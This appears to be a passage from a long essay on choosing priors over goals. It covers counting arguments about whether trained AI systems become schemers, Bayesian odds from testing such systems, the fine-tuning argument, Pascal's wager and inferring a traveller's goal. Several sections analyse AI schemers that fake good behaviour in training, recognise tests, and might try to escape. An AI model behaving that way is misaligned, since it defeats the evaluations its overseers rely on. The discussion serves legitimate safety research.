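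He also asks what should replace indifference. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents committed a murder, most people would give each resident a probability of roughly 1/1,000 of being the murderer, although nobody designed murders to be fair like dice. Belrose and Pope don't explain why that is reasonable. The example differs from the case of an AI's goals, though, because the list of residents is given and each is clearly one suspect, whereas nobody has a list of goals.

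### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger objected that they had counted functions when they should have counted programs. Suppose several data points lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while many others fit the points and then leave it. But many programs compute the line, because we can take the shortest one and fill the remaining space with comments that have no effect.

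For example, suppose every program is 100 bits long. If the line takes 20 bits to write down, the other 80 can be anything, so at least 2⁸⁰ programs compute it. If a program instead stores the data points, and this takes 50 bits, only 50 bits are left to determine all its other answers. There are therefore at most 2⁵⁰ such programs, however many functions they compute. Equal weight on programs favours the line over storing the data by at least 2³⁰, or about a billion, to one. So we would expect learning if we weight programs equally, but overfitting if we weight functions equally.

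Schemers might also benefit from free space. Suppose that specifying the goal that the developers reward takes 40 bits, and a schemer can fill those bits with any goal. It needs k extra bits for the reasoning that leads it to behave well in training. Schemers then outnumber the others by 2⁴⁰⁻ᵏ to one, so they are in the majority only if k is less than 40. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts schemers more than a simpler goal helps them, though he is thinking mainly of how the reasoning hurts performance. Nobody knows either number for a real network, and it isn't obvious that programs are a good model of networks. Hubinger grants that he has no airtight proof that deception is likely, and defends only the style of reasoning.

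### Bertrand's paradox and friendly goals

In 2026, participants in an online debate about AI safety applied Bertrand's paradox to the claim that an AI system would probably have goals incompatible with human survival. A critic of that claim argued that "a random goal" is as incomplete a description as "a random chord". Describing a complicated mind by its goals maps it into a simpler space, which can distort proportions, as the Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

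A defender replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any measure that wasn't deliberately designed to include information about human values. The critic answered that this was another counting argument, which counted measures instead of goals, and that the same objection applied.

The rejoinder is right that "almost any" presupposes a way of counting measures, but the defender doesn't need those words. The assistant knew she should pay $1.50 for her client's hour because all three of her priors agreed, so she didn't have to weigh them against each other. Similarly, if friendly goals are rare under *every* measure that both sides accept as neutral, the defender doesn't have to count the measures. The two sides would still have to agree on which measures are neutral.

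A better objection is that a goal that is rare before training may not be rare afterwards. The critic's analogy was that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. But clever animals often have legs, because natural selection favoured them. The defender agreed that nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes the initial odds.

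### Random weights are not random functions

Giving every setting of the weights equal probability doesn't give every function equal probability. A single artificial neuron is enough to show this. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four possible pairs of inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the probabilities are:

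| What the neuron computes | Uniform over weights | Uniform over functions |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Always "no" | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| "Yes" when the first input is 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| "Yes" only when both inputs are 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| "Yes" when exactly one input is 1 | 0 | 0.06 |

Both columns come from maximum entropy without constraints, but they use different base measures, as the priors over dollars per hour and hours per dollar did. Here, though, the weights produce the function, so Huemer's rule would favour the first column.

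The difference is enormous in larger networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. It can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. If these were equally probable, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions. But in their samples some functions appeared many times, and all of these frequent functions were simple. The curve they fitted to the frequencies implies that the most common function has a probability of about 1% and that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

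They also found that drawing the weights from Gaussian distributions or from uniform ones of various widths made very little difference. This eases the worry about the choice of base measure, but it covers only a few natural ways of drawing weights. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) found that changing the architecture did make a difference. Random networks of the usual kind that fit the training data also did well on new data, but this effect disappeared with an architecture they had designed to have no such bias.

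### Does training resemble random sampling?

A uniform distribution over weights can serve as a prior for *trained* networks only if SGD finds roughly the same functions as drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. A version of this idea, the *volume hypothesis*, holds that networks generalise because weights that generalise well take up most of the space of weights that fit the data.

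Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two procedures on images of handwritten digits. They trained a million networks on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones, then tested them on 100 new images, which can be classified in about 10³⁰ ways. Drawing random weights until a network fit the training images would have taken far too long, so they approximated this procedure with a million samples from a Gaussian process. The approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. On average, the trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the new images and the Gaussian process samples misclassified 1.61%. Under a uniform prior over functions, the figure would have been 50%. In both samples, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability.

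*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from a small experiment with points arranged in spirals. It estimated how much of the weight space gave each level of accuracy, and found that most networks that fit the training data also did very well on new data.

Later work found limits. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights directly, without the approximation, until they found networks that made no training errors. This was feasible only for two-way classification with up to 32 training examples. The random networks did worse on new data than SGD-trained networks, and widening the network helped SGD but not random sampling. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a similar result for matrix factorisation,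 a simplified model of a network. In their setting, random sampling generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. They report that Yang and colleagues (2026), who worked with larger datasets, found random solutions that were often as good as those of highly tuned SGD. To cover the range between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose 76,000 to 152,000 weights could each be only −1 or +1. They tested three architectures on images of digits and of clothing, with ten categories in each. A method from statistical physics let them estimate how many weight settings combine perfect training accuracy with each level of accuracy on new images. Averaging their six combinations of architecture and dataset gives:

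| Training images | Accuracy of typical random network | Accuracy after SGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31% | 54% | 23 |
| 300 | 65% | 75% | 10 |
| 600 | 71% | 79% | 8 |

The gap clearly narrows between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 the pattern is weaker, because the gap for SGD narrows in three of the six cases and widens slightly in the other three. Pakman and colleagues also note that ordinary networks have continuous weights and are much larger.

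These experiments support a uniform prior over weights as a rough guide to which functions training finds, at least when there is plenty of data. With little data, the training method adds a strong bias. Either way, the prior is useful because it matches how developers produce networks, which an observer could not have known without the experiments.

The experiments don't measure how much of the weight space belongs to schemers. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that good solutions may dominate because they occupy many regions, even if each is small. Comparing schemers with non-schemers would likewise require adding up all the regions of each kind. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) works on measuring the region around one trained network, which is a start, but nobody can yet recognise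 every region that contains a schemer. Accuracy on new images doesn't help either, because a schemer would label them correctly too.

### What behaviour can show about a trained system's goals

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalls an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. The problem disappeared when the researchers moved the coin to a random place in just a couple of per cent of the training levels.

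Both goals fitted the original training equally well, so the result is evidence about the prior that training imposes. That prior favoured going right. But it can't have spread probability evenly over all the rules that fit, because a huge number of strange rules would also have fitted the few altered levels. The commenter makes a similar point about chatbots, which follow instructions in other languages although developers gave them examples mostly in English. Training seems to favour a few fairly natural goals, and the goal that developers intended may or may not be the one it favours most.

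Another commenter replied that this evidence doesn't extend to a system that understands its training. Unlike the game-playing agent, a schemer could pretend to want the coin, so moving the coin would not expose the schemer. By Bayes' rule, a schemer that behaves perfectly in training has the same likelihood as an honest system, so the prior odds between them don't change.

Tests can change those odds only if a schemer sometimes fails to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an honest system passes every test, while a schemer mistakes one test in ten for a real opportunity and misbehaves. Each test passed then multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.9. If releasing an honest system gains one unit and releasing a schemer loses 50, release is worthwhile when the probability of scheming is below 1/51, or about 2%.

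| Prior | Probability before testing | After 27 clean tests | Clean tests needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and Pope's estimate | 0.1% | 0.006% | 0 |
| Carlsmith's estimate | 25% | 1.9% | 27 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ schemers to one non-schemer | almost 100% | almost 100% | 696 |

The first two priors differ materially before testing but not after 27 clean tests. A few hundred clean tests outweigh even the third prior, which looks hopeless. But these figures hold only if the tests are independent, and a schemer that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. If it recognises all of them, the second column never changes and the three observers keep disagreeing.

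A failed test is also harder to interpret than this model assumes. Carlsmith notes that systems which only want reward on the current task may fake good behaviour or even try to escape in order to get it. Bad behaviour would then show that something is wrong with the system's goals but not that it is a schemer, so the observer would again need a prior over the goals that could explain what she saw.

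## A designer of the universe with unknown purposes

An observer can usually watch an agent do more than one thing, but if someone designed the universe, we have only one piece of the designer's work. Physicists have found that life could not exist if certain constants, such as the strength of the nuclear force, had been slightly different. The *fine-tuning argument* tries to infer a designer from this, on the grounds that constants that allow life are more probable if someone designed the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a rival explanation, that many universes exist and conditions vary between them.

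Imagine that a million universes are possible and only one permits life. If chance alone decides and each is equally likely, the probability of life is one in a million. Its probability under design depends on what the designer might want:

| Prior over the designer's aims | Probability of life under design | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to want any universe | 0.000001 | the same |
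| 10% on wanting life, the rest as above | 0.1000009 | about 100,000 times higher |
| 10% on wanting life, 10% on wanting no life, the rest as above | 0.1000008 | about 100,000 times higher |

An observer who gave design a probability of one in a thousand would keep that probability under the first prior and raise it to 99% under the second. The third prior gives nearly the same result as the second because opposite aims don't cancel. A designer who wants life raises the probability of life from one in a million to 1, while a designer who wants no life can lower it only to 0.

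Maximum entropy produces the first prior if the observer lists the universes a designer might want. If she instead lists three attitudes the designer might have (wanting life, wanting no life and not caring), maximum entropy gives each a probability of one third, and life becomes about 333,000 times more probable under design than under chance. Equal weights therefore make the existence of life either useless or overwhelming as evidence for design, depending on which list she uses.

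### Sober's objection

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that nobody has grounds for the 10%. Showing that life is improbable by chance is not enough, because it may be just as improbable under design. To compare the two, we need to know something about the designer's aims that we didn't infer from the fact that life exists. Otherwise, someone who found a universe of three iron atoms could say that the designer must have wanted three iron atoms.

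Donahue, in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, defends the fine-tuning argument but accepts this part of the objection. He borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Rota. If a poker dealer deals himself three royal flushes in a row, we suspect cheating. Any other exact series of three hands is just as improbable, but most don't make us suspicious, because we know which hands a cheat would want.

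Some defenders try to avoid the problem by including the desire for life in the hypothesis. They compare it to a detective's theory, which is that Smith murdered Charles, not just that Smith did something at the scene. This makes life certain if the hypothesis is true, but it also makes the hypothesis less probable. If the observer thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a designer exists, and a 10% chance that a designer would want life, the combined hypothesis starts at one in ten thousand. She gets the same answer as before, and she still needs the 10% estimate of whether a designer would want life.

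Other defenders reply that complete ignorance of a designer's aims would have absurd consequences. If the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, a sceptic who knew nothing about those aims would have to say this was no evidence for God. Donahue agrees that this defeats the claim that we can never know anything about a designer's aims. But it doesn't establish how probable it is that a designer would want life, and Donahue thinks defenders still have to argue for a probability.

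### Weisberg and White on strict laws

In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg granted that a designer would want life, but asked why such a designer would be any more likely than chance to produce strict laws, meaning laws that permit life under few settings of the constants. The strictness of the laws is the modern discovery, since people have always known that life exists. White (2011), in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it*, replied that the assumptions Weisberg had granted were already enough to make strictness relevant. Weisberg responded in *The Argument from Divine Indifference* (2012).

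Dorst and Dorst trace the disagreement to two ways of being indifferent about the designer's choice in *Splitting the (In)Difference*. Weisberg treats every life-permitting universe as equally likely, since we have no idea which a designer would favour. White's argument suggests treating every level of strictness as equally likely, since a designer can adjust the constants to produce life under any laws.

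To illustrate the difference, suppose there are two possible sets of laws, each with a million settings of the constants. Under the strict laws one setting permits life, and under the lax laws 500,000 do. An observer initially considers chance and a designer who ensures life equally likely.

| The designer is equally likely to choose | Odds of design, given life | Given life and strict laws | Given life and lax laws |
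|---|---|---|---|
| any life-permitting universe (Weisberg) | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| either set of laws (White) | 4 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Bradley (2012), in *Weisberg on design*, makes strictness matter in another way, by taking the laws as given and treating life as the evidence. Under the lax laws, life is twice as probable with this designer as without one, and under the strict laws it is a million times as probable. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute. On Weisberg's assumption, a designer would almost never choose the strict laws, so finding them lowers the odds of design to 1 to 250,000. Finding life then multiplies the odds by a million, bringing them back to 4 to 1. Bradley reaches a million to one only if strict laws are no evidence against a designer.

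The better assumption depends on how a designer would work. Dorst and Dorst compare White's designer to a novelist who has decided that the hero will overcome a challenge. The novelist controls the whole story, so we have no reason to expect an easy challenge. They think this picture suits a designer who cares mainly about the laws and fills in the details later. Weisberg's assumption suits a designer who compares finished universes and picks one.

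They don't think we need to decide between White's assumption and Weisberg's. If the observer gives White's a probability of 1% and Weisberg's 99%, strict laws raise the odds of design from 4:1 to about 10,000:1. For the real universe, they use an estimate that one random setting in 10⁵³ permits life. Strict laws are then evidence for design if the probability of White's assumption is above 2 in 10⁵³, roughly the chance of tossing 175 heads in a row.

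However, Dorst and Dorst extend this generosity only to the designer hypothesis. They take it as sure, or sure enough, that every life-permitting universe is equally likely without a designer. Suppose the observer also thinks that, if life arose without a designer, there is a 1% chance that some undiscovered principle makes both sets of laws equally likely to accompany it. Strict laws are then no more probable with a designer than without one, and the odds return to 4 to 1. The tiny probability has a large effect only if she is far more certain about undesigned universes than about designers.

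### Reasons to want life

A defender who wants to give a designer more than a tiny probability of making life has to say why life would appeal to a designer. The physicist Luke Barnes suggests that if a designer could have n reasons for making a universe, and one of them is to produce life, the probability of acting on that reason is at least 1/n. Barnes puts the probability of a life-permitting universe without God at 1 in 10¹³⁶, and n is surely smaller than 10¹³⁶.

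Donahue replies that n is infinite. A designer might want black holes, exactly three electrons, or a constant just outside the range that permits life. Infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one, so the observer has to assign some reasons a higher probability than others. Like Rota, Donahue assigns life a higher probability because it has *objective value*, meaning that it is good regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A designer therefore has a strong reason to make life and no comparable reason to make three iron atoms, which lack such value.

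Someone who doubts that anything is objectively good can still use this argument. Donahue gives objective value a probability of one in a billion, and gives a designer one chance in a billion of making life if such value exists. The product is 10⁻¹⁸, which is far larger than 10⁻¹³⁶. But in the example with a million universes, adding 10⁻¹⁸ to one in a million would make almost no difference, so this version of the argument depends on life being extraordinarily improbable by chance. Manson (2018), in *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics*, also denies that "one in a billion" is a generous concession. Sceptics complain that defenders have given no reason to think the probability is higher under design than under chance, and naming a small number doesn't provide one.

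If the designer is perfectly good by definition, it is easier to explain why it would want life. But this charitable assumption makes the suffering that life has brought harder to explain, because a good designer would presumably dislike it. Many believers answer that we can't judge what reasons God might have for allowing suffering, a position called *sceptical theism*. Yet if we can't judge those reasons, it is hard to see how we can judge God's reasons for creating life. Donahue, in *Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly*, concludes that most arguments for sceptical theism undercut the fine-tuning argument. Boyce responds with a version of the fine-tuning argument that doesn't rely on prior judgements about what God would intend.

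Wanting minds is also different from wanting fine-tuned constants. Sinhababu (2016), in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love*, points out that the laws connecting matter to minds might have permitted minds under any physical constants, so that even two electrons could fall in love. Under such laws, a designer who wanted minds would not have needed to fine-tune anything.

Donahue replies by taking the actual laws connecting matter to minds as given, on the grounds that they are no less probable under design than without it. He compares them to the exact position of a fingerprint on a gun, which neither prosecution nor defence can explain, though the fingerprint still identifies the suspect. This reply needs another assumption about the designer's aims, namely that restrictive laws were as likely under a designer who wanted minds as by chance. If such a designer would choose them one time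 in a thousand, and they are to be expected without a designer, the advantage falls from 100,000 to about 100.

Some critics of the fine-tuning argument say that God would have been indifferent between certain features of our universe and their opposites. Metcalf (2022) argues in *Against Indifference Objections to the Fine-Tuning Argument* that those features are even more surprising if there is no God.

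### Pascal's wager and opposite demands

A person who can't tell whether God exists still has to choose how to live. In the *Pensées*, published posthumously in 1670, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that she should bet on God. If God exists, a believer gains infinite happiness, and if not, she loses little. Belief therefore has the higher expected value as long as the probability that God exists is above zero. Denis Diderot objected that an imam could reason in the same way.

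The *many-gods objection* develops Diderot's point. Rival gods alone don't defeat the wager. If each of ten gods has a probability of 0.001 and rewards only its own worshippers with a million units, worshipping any one of them is worth 1,000 units on average. Even after subtracting one unit for the burden of worship, that is much better than worshipping none. A person therefore has a strong reason to worship one of the gods, even though she has no reason to prefer any particular one.

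Cancellation requires opposite demands. Let god A reward those who worship and god B reward those who refuse, with the same reward V. If their probabilities are p_A and p_B, and worship costs c, the expected gain from worshipping instead of refusing is

(p_A − p_B) × V − c

Equal probabilities remove V altogether and leave only the cost. With c set to 1, a small difference between the probabilities has these effects:

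| Reward V | Both gods at 0.00100 | A at 0.00101, B at 0.00100 | A at 0.00100, B at 0.00101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1 | −0.99 | −1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | −1 | +9 | −11 |
| 1,000,000,000 | −1 | +9,999 | −10,001 |

Worship is the better bet whenever p_A exceeds p_B by more than c/V. When the reward is a billion units, a difference of just over one in a billion is enough. An observer of the taxis or the walkers could ignore a difference that small.

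Critics of Pascal's wager argue that opposite demands balance because we can imagine the reverse of any demand a god might make and have no evidence for either. Gallow applied the same kind of reversal to random desires. J. L. Mackie gave the opposite demand some plausibility in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) by suggesting that a god might prefer honest doubters to people who made themselves believe for gain.

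Defenders reply that the two gods are not equally likely. Jeff Jordan, in *Pascal's Wager* (2006), objects that gods invented by philosophers have no tradition behind them. Even if a tradition is weak evidence, it can matter. Suppose people would have come to worship A with probability 0.9 if A exists and 0.8 if B does. Their worship then raises the odds of A against B from even to 9 to 8, which is enough to affect the decision when the reward is a million units. Critics can answer with equally weak evidence for B, since a god who wanted to test people's honesty might well stay silent. The decision then depends on which of the two weak pieces of evidence is stronger.

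Maximum entropy gives this balance only if the list of possible gods is suitable. Suppose a critic divides B into two gods who both reward everyone who refuses to worship, one because refusing shows honesty and the other because it shows independence. If the three gods share the original total probability of 0.002 equally and the reward is a million units, worship loses about 668 units on average, even though nobody has learned anything about the gods.

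She could instead give a range for the difference between p_A and p_B. Donahue favours such ranges for propositions we have no evidence about. But if the difference could be anywhere from −0.00001 to 0.00001 and the reward is a billion units, her expected gain could be anywhere from −10,001 to +9,999, so she can't use the range to decide.

If the reward is infinite, as in Pascal's wager, a slight difference in probability no longer helps, because worshipping and refusing both have infinite expected value as long as each has some chance of earning the reward. George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties in favour of the more probable reward, which makes the difference matter again but adds a rule to expected value. Alan Hájek showed in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) that the same problem arises even with one god. Someone who tosses a coin and worships only if it lands heads has half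 the chance of an infinite reward that a committed worshipper has, but the same infinite expected value.

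## One traveller judged under four priors

Nobody can watch a designer make a second universe, but a person walking through a railway station gives away more of his plans with every step. An observer sees a traveller come down from a platform. He may want the exit, the café or the bakery, and each step he takes towards the exit is twice as likely if the exit is his goal as if either of the others is. The observer might start from any of four priors:

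| Prior | Exit | Café | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Equal by group | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Past frequencies | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Simplicity | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |

The second prior divides the probability equally between leaving and buying food, then splits the food share equally between the two food goals. Maximum entropy without constraints gives the first prior if the base measure counts places, and the second if it counts kinds of errand. The third is based on what earlier travellers wanted. The fourth is based on assumed description lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits for the three goals, and halves the weight for each extra bit.

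After five steps towards the exit, the traveller turns into a corridor that leads only to the café and the bakery. The observer could now fetch him a coffee, which is worth +10 if he is going to the café and −10 if he isn't.

| Prior | Exit, after one step | Exit, after five steps | Café, in the corridor | Expected value of fetching coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
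| Equal by group | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Past frequencies | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.22 | −5.6 |
| Simplicity | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.67 | +3.3 |

The four estimates moved much closer together over the five steps, then apart again once the traveller entered the corridor. Every step so far, and any further step along the corridor, is equally likely whether the traveller is going to the café or the bakery, so the odds between those two stay exactly as they were in each prior. An observer with the simplicity prior fetches the coffee, one with the frequency prior doesn't, and the other two have no reason to choose either way.

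### When priors converge

Bayes' rule multiplies both observers' odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds never changes. The odds on the exit start at 4 to 3 under the simplicity prior and 1 to 9 under the frequencies, a twelvefold difference. After five steps, they are 128 to 3 and 32 to 9, still twelve times apart. The probabilities converge only because very different odds can all correspond to probabilities close to 1.

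A twelvefold difference in prior odds is equivalent to a head start of about 3.6 steps, because each step doubles the odds. The probability that the traveller is heading for the exit reaches 0.99 after seven steps under the simplicity and group priors, eight under the equal prior and ten under the frequencies. Even a small remaining gap can change the decision. An action that gains 1 if he is leaving and loses 20 if he isn't is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.952. After five steps, it is worthwhile under the group prior (0.97) but not under the equal prior (0.94).

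Observers with different priors end up agreeing on the true goal if four conditions hold:

- Each of them gave the true goal some probability at the start.
- The behaviour keeps favouring the true goal over every rival, and the evidence doesn't fade too fast. If the first step multiplied the odds by 1.5, the next by 1.25, and so on with the excess halving each time, infinitely many steps would multiply the odds by only 2.4.
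- They use the same behaviour model, and it is accurate. If they share a wrong one, they may agree on the wrong goal.
- The goal stays the same.

The corridor breaks the second condition. General convergence theorems don't help, because many of them concern predictions of observations. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the forecasts of two Bayesians who agree on what is possible will almost surely converge. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a more specific bound in *Agents and Devices*. If the correct description of a system has prior weight w, the total extra loss from predicting with the whole mixture of descriptions is at most log(1/w), however long the observation lasts. They conclude that the bias of the prior "quickly vanishes with evidence". They make this claim about predicting a mechanical device, and it is right for predictions. In the corridor, all four observers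 forecast the next step equally well but still disagree about the coffee.

One of their own simulations shows the same thing. A triangle moves through a grid with four coloured balloons, any of which could be its goal. When the triangle enters a corridor, the model gives the magenta balloon a lower probability but doesn't single out any of the other three.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls a state a critical decision point if people with different goals would act differently there. The robot looks for these states by calculating how much the predicted actions differ. It starts from a uniform prior over goals and gives equal weight to every valid way of pursuing each goal. A poor prior soon stops mattering at a critical decision point, but in the corridor the robot's estimate of the traveller's goal would depend entirely on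 the uniform prior.

### Travellers who change their minds

People often assume that goals change. In maze experiments, Baker and colleagues measured the correlation between volunteers' judgements and those of models with different priors over goals. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Prior over goals | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal, with the later path visible |
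|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal with possible stops on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |

A rule that used only the figure's latest move scored 0.96 and 0.91, so the best model was only slightly better on average. The differences are clearest where the latest move was ambiguous. If a figure had walked round a wall instead of through a gap in it, volunteers remembered this and thought the goal behind the gap less likely. The best-fitting probability of a change of goal at each step was 0.25 in the first task and 0.65 in the second, so the prior people seem to use depends on what they are asked. The correlations measure only agreement with people, who may be wrong about goals.

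If the traveller can change his mind, the probabilities under the four priors never fully converge, because his earlier steps become weaker evidence of his current goal and the prior continues to matter. Suppose he has a 0.25 probability of drawing a new goal from the prior after each step. As he keeps walking towards the exit, the probability that he wants it levels off at 0.82 under the equal prior, 0.88 under the group prior, 0.73 under the frequencies and 0.90 under the simplicity prior.

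### Learning what travellers usually want

The frequencies have an obvious advantage over the other three priors because they are information about travellers. Using them is consistent with maximum entropy, since an observer who knows the frequencies can impose them as constraints. Those constraints then fully determine the prior.

She may have counted only a few people, though. Suppose she starts by treating every possible set of frequencies as equally likely, then sees ten travellers, of whom one leaves, two go to the café and seven to the bakery. Her probabilities for the next traveller are 2/13, 3/13 and 8/13, which makes fetching the coffee worth −4.5. With a hundred travellers in the same proportions, it is worth −5.4. Before she has seen anyone, this method gives the equal prior, so maximum entropy is her starting point here, and a few dozen observations replace it.

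She also has to decide which travellers to count. People who arrive at seven in the morning without luggage may want different things from people in general, and the narrower the group, the fewer examples she has. A hierarchical model handles this by treating each agent's goal as a draw from a population and learning about the population and the agent together. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, tested such a model on simulated agents with different but related reward functions, each observed for 50 steps. Acting on the rewards it inferred lost less value than acting on those inferred by a model that assumed one reward function for everybody, and the advantage grew with the number of agents. The test favoured the hierarchical model, because the simulated rewards came from the kind of population it assumes.

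Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a prior from about a thousand household tasks in a simulator, such as walking to a cup or carrying it to the bedroom. They used Ziebart's maximum entropy model for behaviour but not for the prior. Their "prior" is a set of starting weights for a neural network that computes rewards, chosen so that a little training on a new task leads to a good reward function. After five demonstrations of each new task, agents acting on the inferred rewards succeeded this often:

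| Starting point | Houses seen before | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prior | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Random weights | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Weights trained to do well on the average earlier task | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| Learned prior, without any demonstrations | 20.7% | 25.3% |

The method in the third row used the same past tasks as the first but did worse than using no past tasks. So experience of other agents can hurt if the observer summarises it badly, here by looking for one reward function that suits everyone. In a simpler set of navigation tasks, random weights caught up with the learned prior after about 20 demonstrations, as one would expect when each demonstration is informative.

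### Asking a language model

Researchers often have no counts of how frequently people pursue each goal, so they increasingly take the prior from a language model, on the grounds that its training text contains a great deal about what people want. An early version, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), used only the statistics of letters. In it, an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks to spell an English word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell 150 to 800 words, too many to consider one by one, so the model proposes words that plausibly continue the letters already stacked and then applies Bayes' rule to those.

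Large language models can do this for ordinary activities. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm helps a person steering it with a joystick. A language model proposes goals from a description of the scene, and the person's movements raise or lower the weight of each. Once the arm holds a sponge, "clean the plate" is a sensible proposal and "put it in the microwave" is possible but unlikely. Twelve volunteers spent less time steering with this system than with existing ones and were more satisfied with it. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the choice of prior contributed.

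The method does help with the first condition for convergence. A goal that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Fu and colleagues ask for new proposals as the task goes on, and if the person's movements fit none of them, the robot hands back full control. The traveller's observer has no such safeguard, and all four of her priors give zero probability to the possibility that he is looking for the toilets.

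A good prior is of little use to an observer who can't update it. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four language models a list of candidate goals and part of an agent's sequence of actions, in planning puzzles such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. They compared the answers with a method that counts how many of each goal's indispensable steps the agent has already taken. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked highest:

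| | 10% of actions seen | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| Counting indispensable steps | 45% | 69% | 99% |

GPT-4o did no better with the complete sequence than with a tenth of it, which Gusmão and colleagues attribute to its staying anchored to prior knowledge. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, failed on most problems. Much of GPT-OSS-20B's early lead may come from hedging rather than from a good prior. In the block puzzles, with a tenth of the actions visible, it returned an average of 6.6 of about 20 goals, compared with 1.3 for the counting method. People also don't generally write about puzzle goals, so we can't infer much from the test about how well a language model would guess what travellers want.

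The language model does even more in *AutoToM* (2025), where it proposes the possible mental states and also estimates the probabilities that link them to actions. A mistaken idea about people can then enter both the prior and the behaviour model, and more observations may not correct it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) gives the language model a fixed list of hypotheses with their prior probabilities and compares its conclusions with an exact Bayesian calculation. This check separates errors in updating from errors in the prior.

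### Simplicity and its language

The simplicity prior needs no data about other travellers, and people do seem to favour simple goals. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, describes an experiment in which sixteen observers watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese. In one version it ran more or less directly, and in the other it first went to a particular unmarked spot. The direct runs all crossed that spot too, so "get to the cheese by way of the spot" was a possible goal in both versions. Observers of the direct runs kept predicting direct runs. Observers of the detours also expected direct runs at first, but moved steadily towards the complex goal as they saw more detours. The paper's model reproduces these results with a prior that favours simple goals by a fixed factor, though Baker and colleagues add that an observer may have to learn the prior.

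The general form of the idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed giving each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits when written as a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting reward functions this way but don't test it. In their experiments, they give the four balloons equal weight.

Description length depends on the language. If the observer's language describes the bakery in 2 bits and the café in 3, the coffee is worth −3.3 instead of +3.3. Defenders of the method answer that lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This is a good answer when there is plenty of evidence, because the constant then becomes unimportant. In the corridor, the observer has no evidence about the two shops, so a difference of one bit determines whether the coffee's value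 is positive or negative.

How fast weight falls with length is also a choice. Orseau and colleagues consider doubling the penalty on agents' goals in some comparisons, because otherwise almost anything might look like an agent. Doubling the penalty for the traveller would raise the café's probability in the corridor from 2/3 to 4/5 and the value of the coffee from 3.3 to 6.

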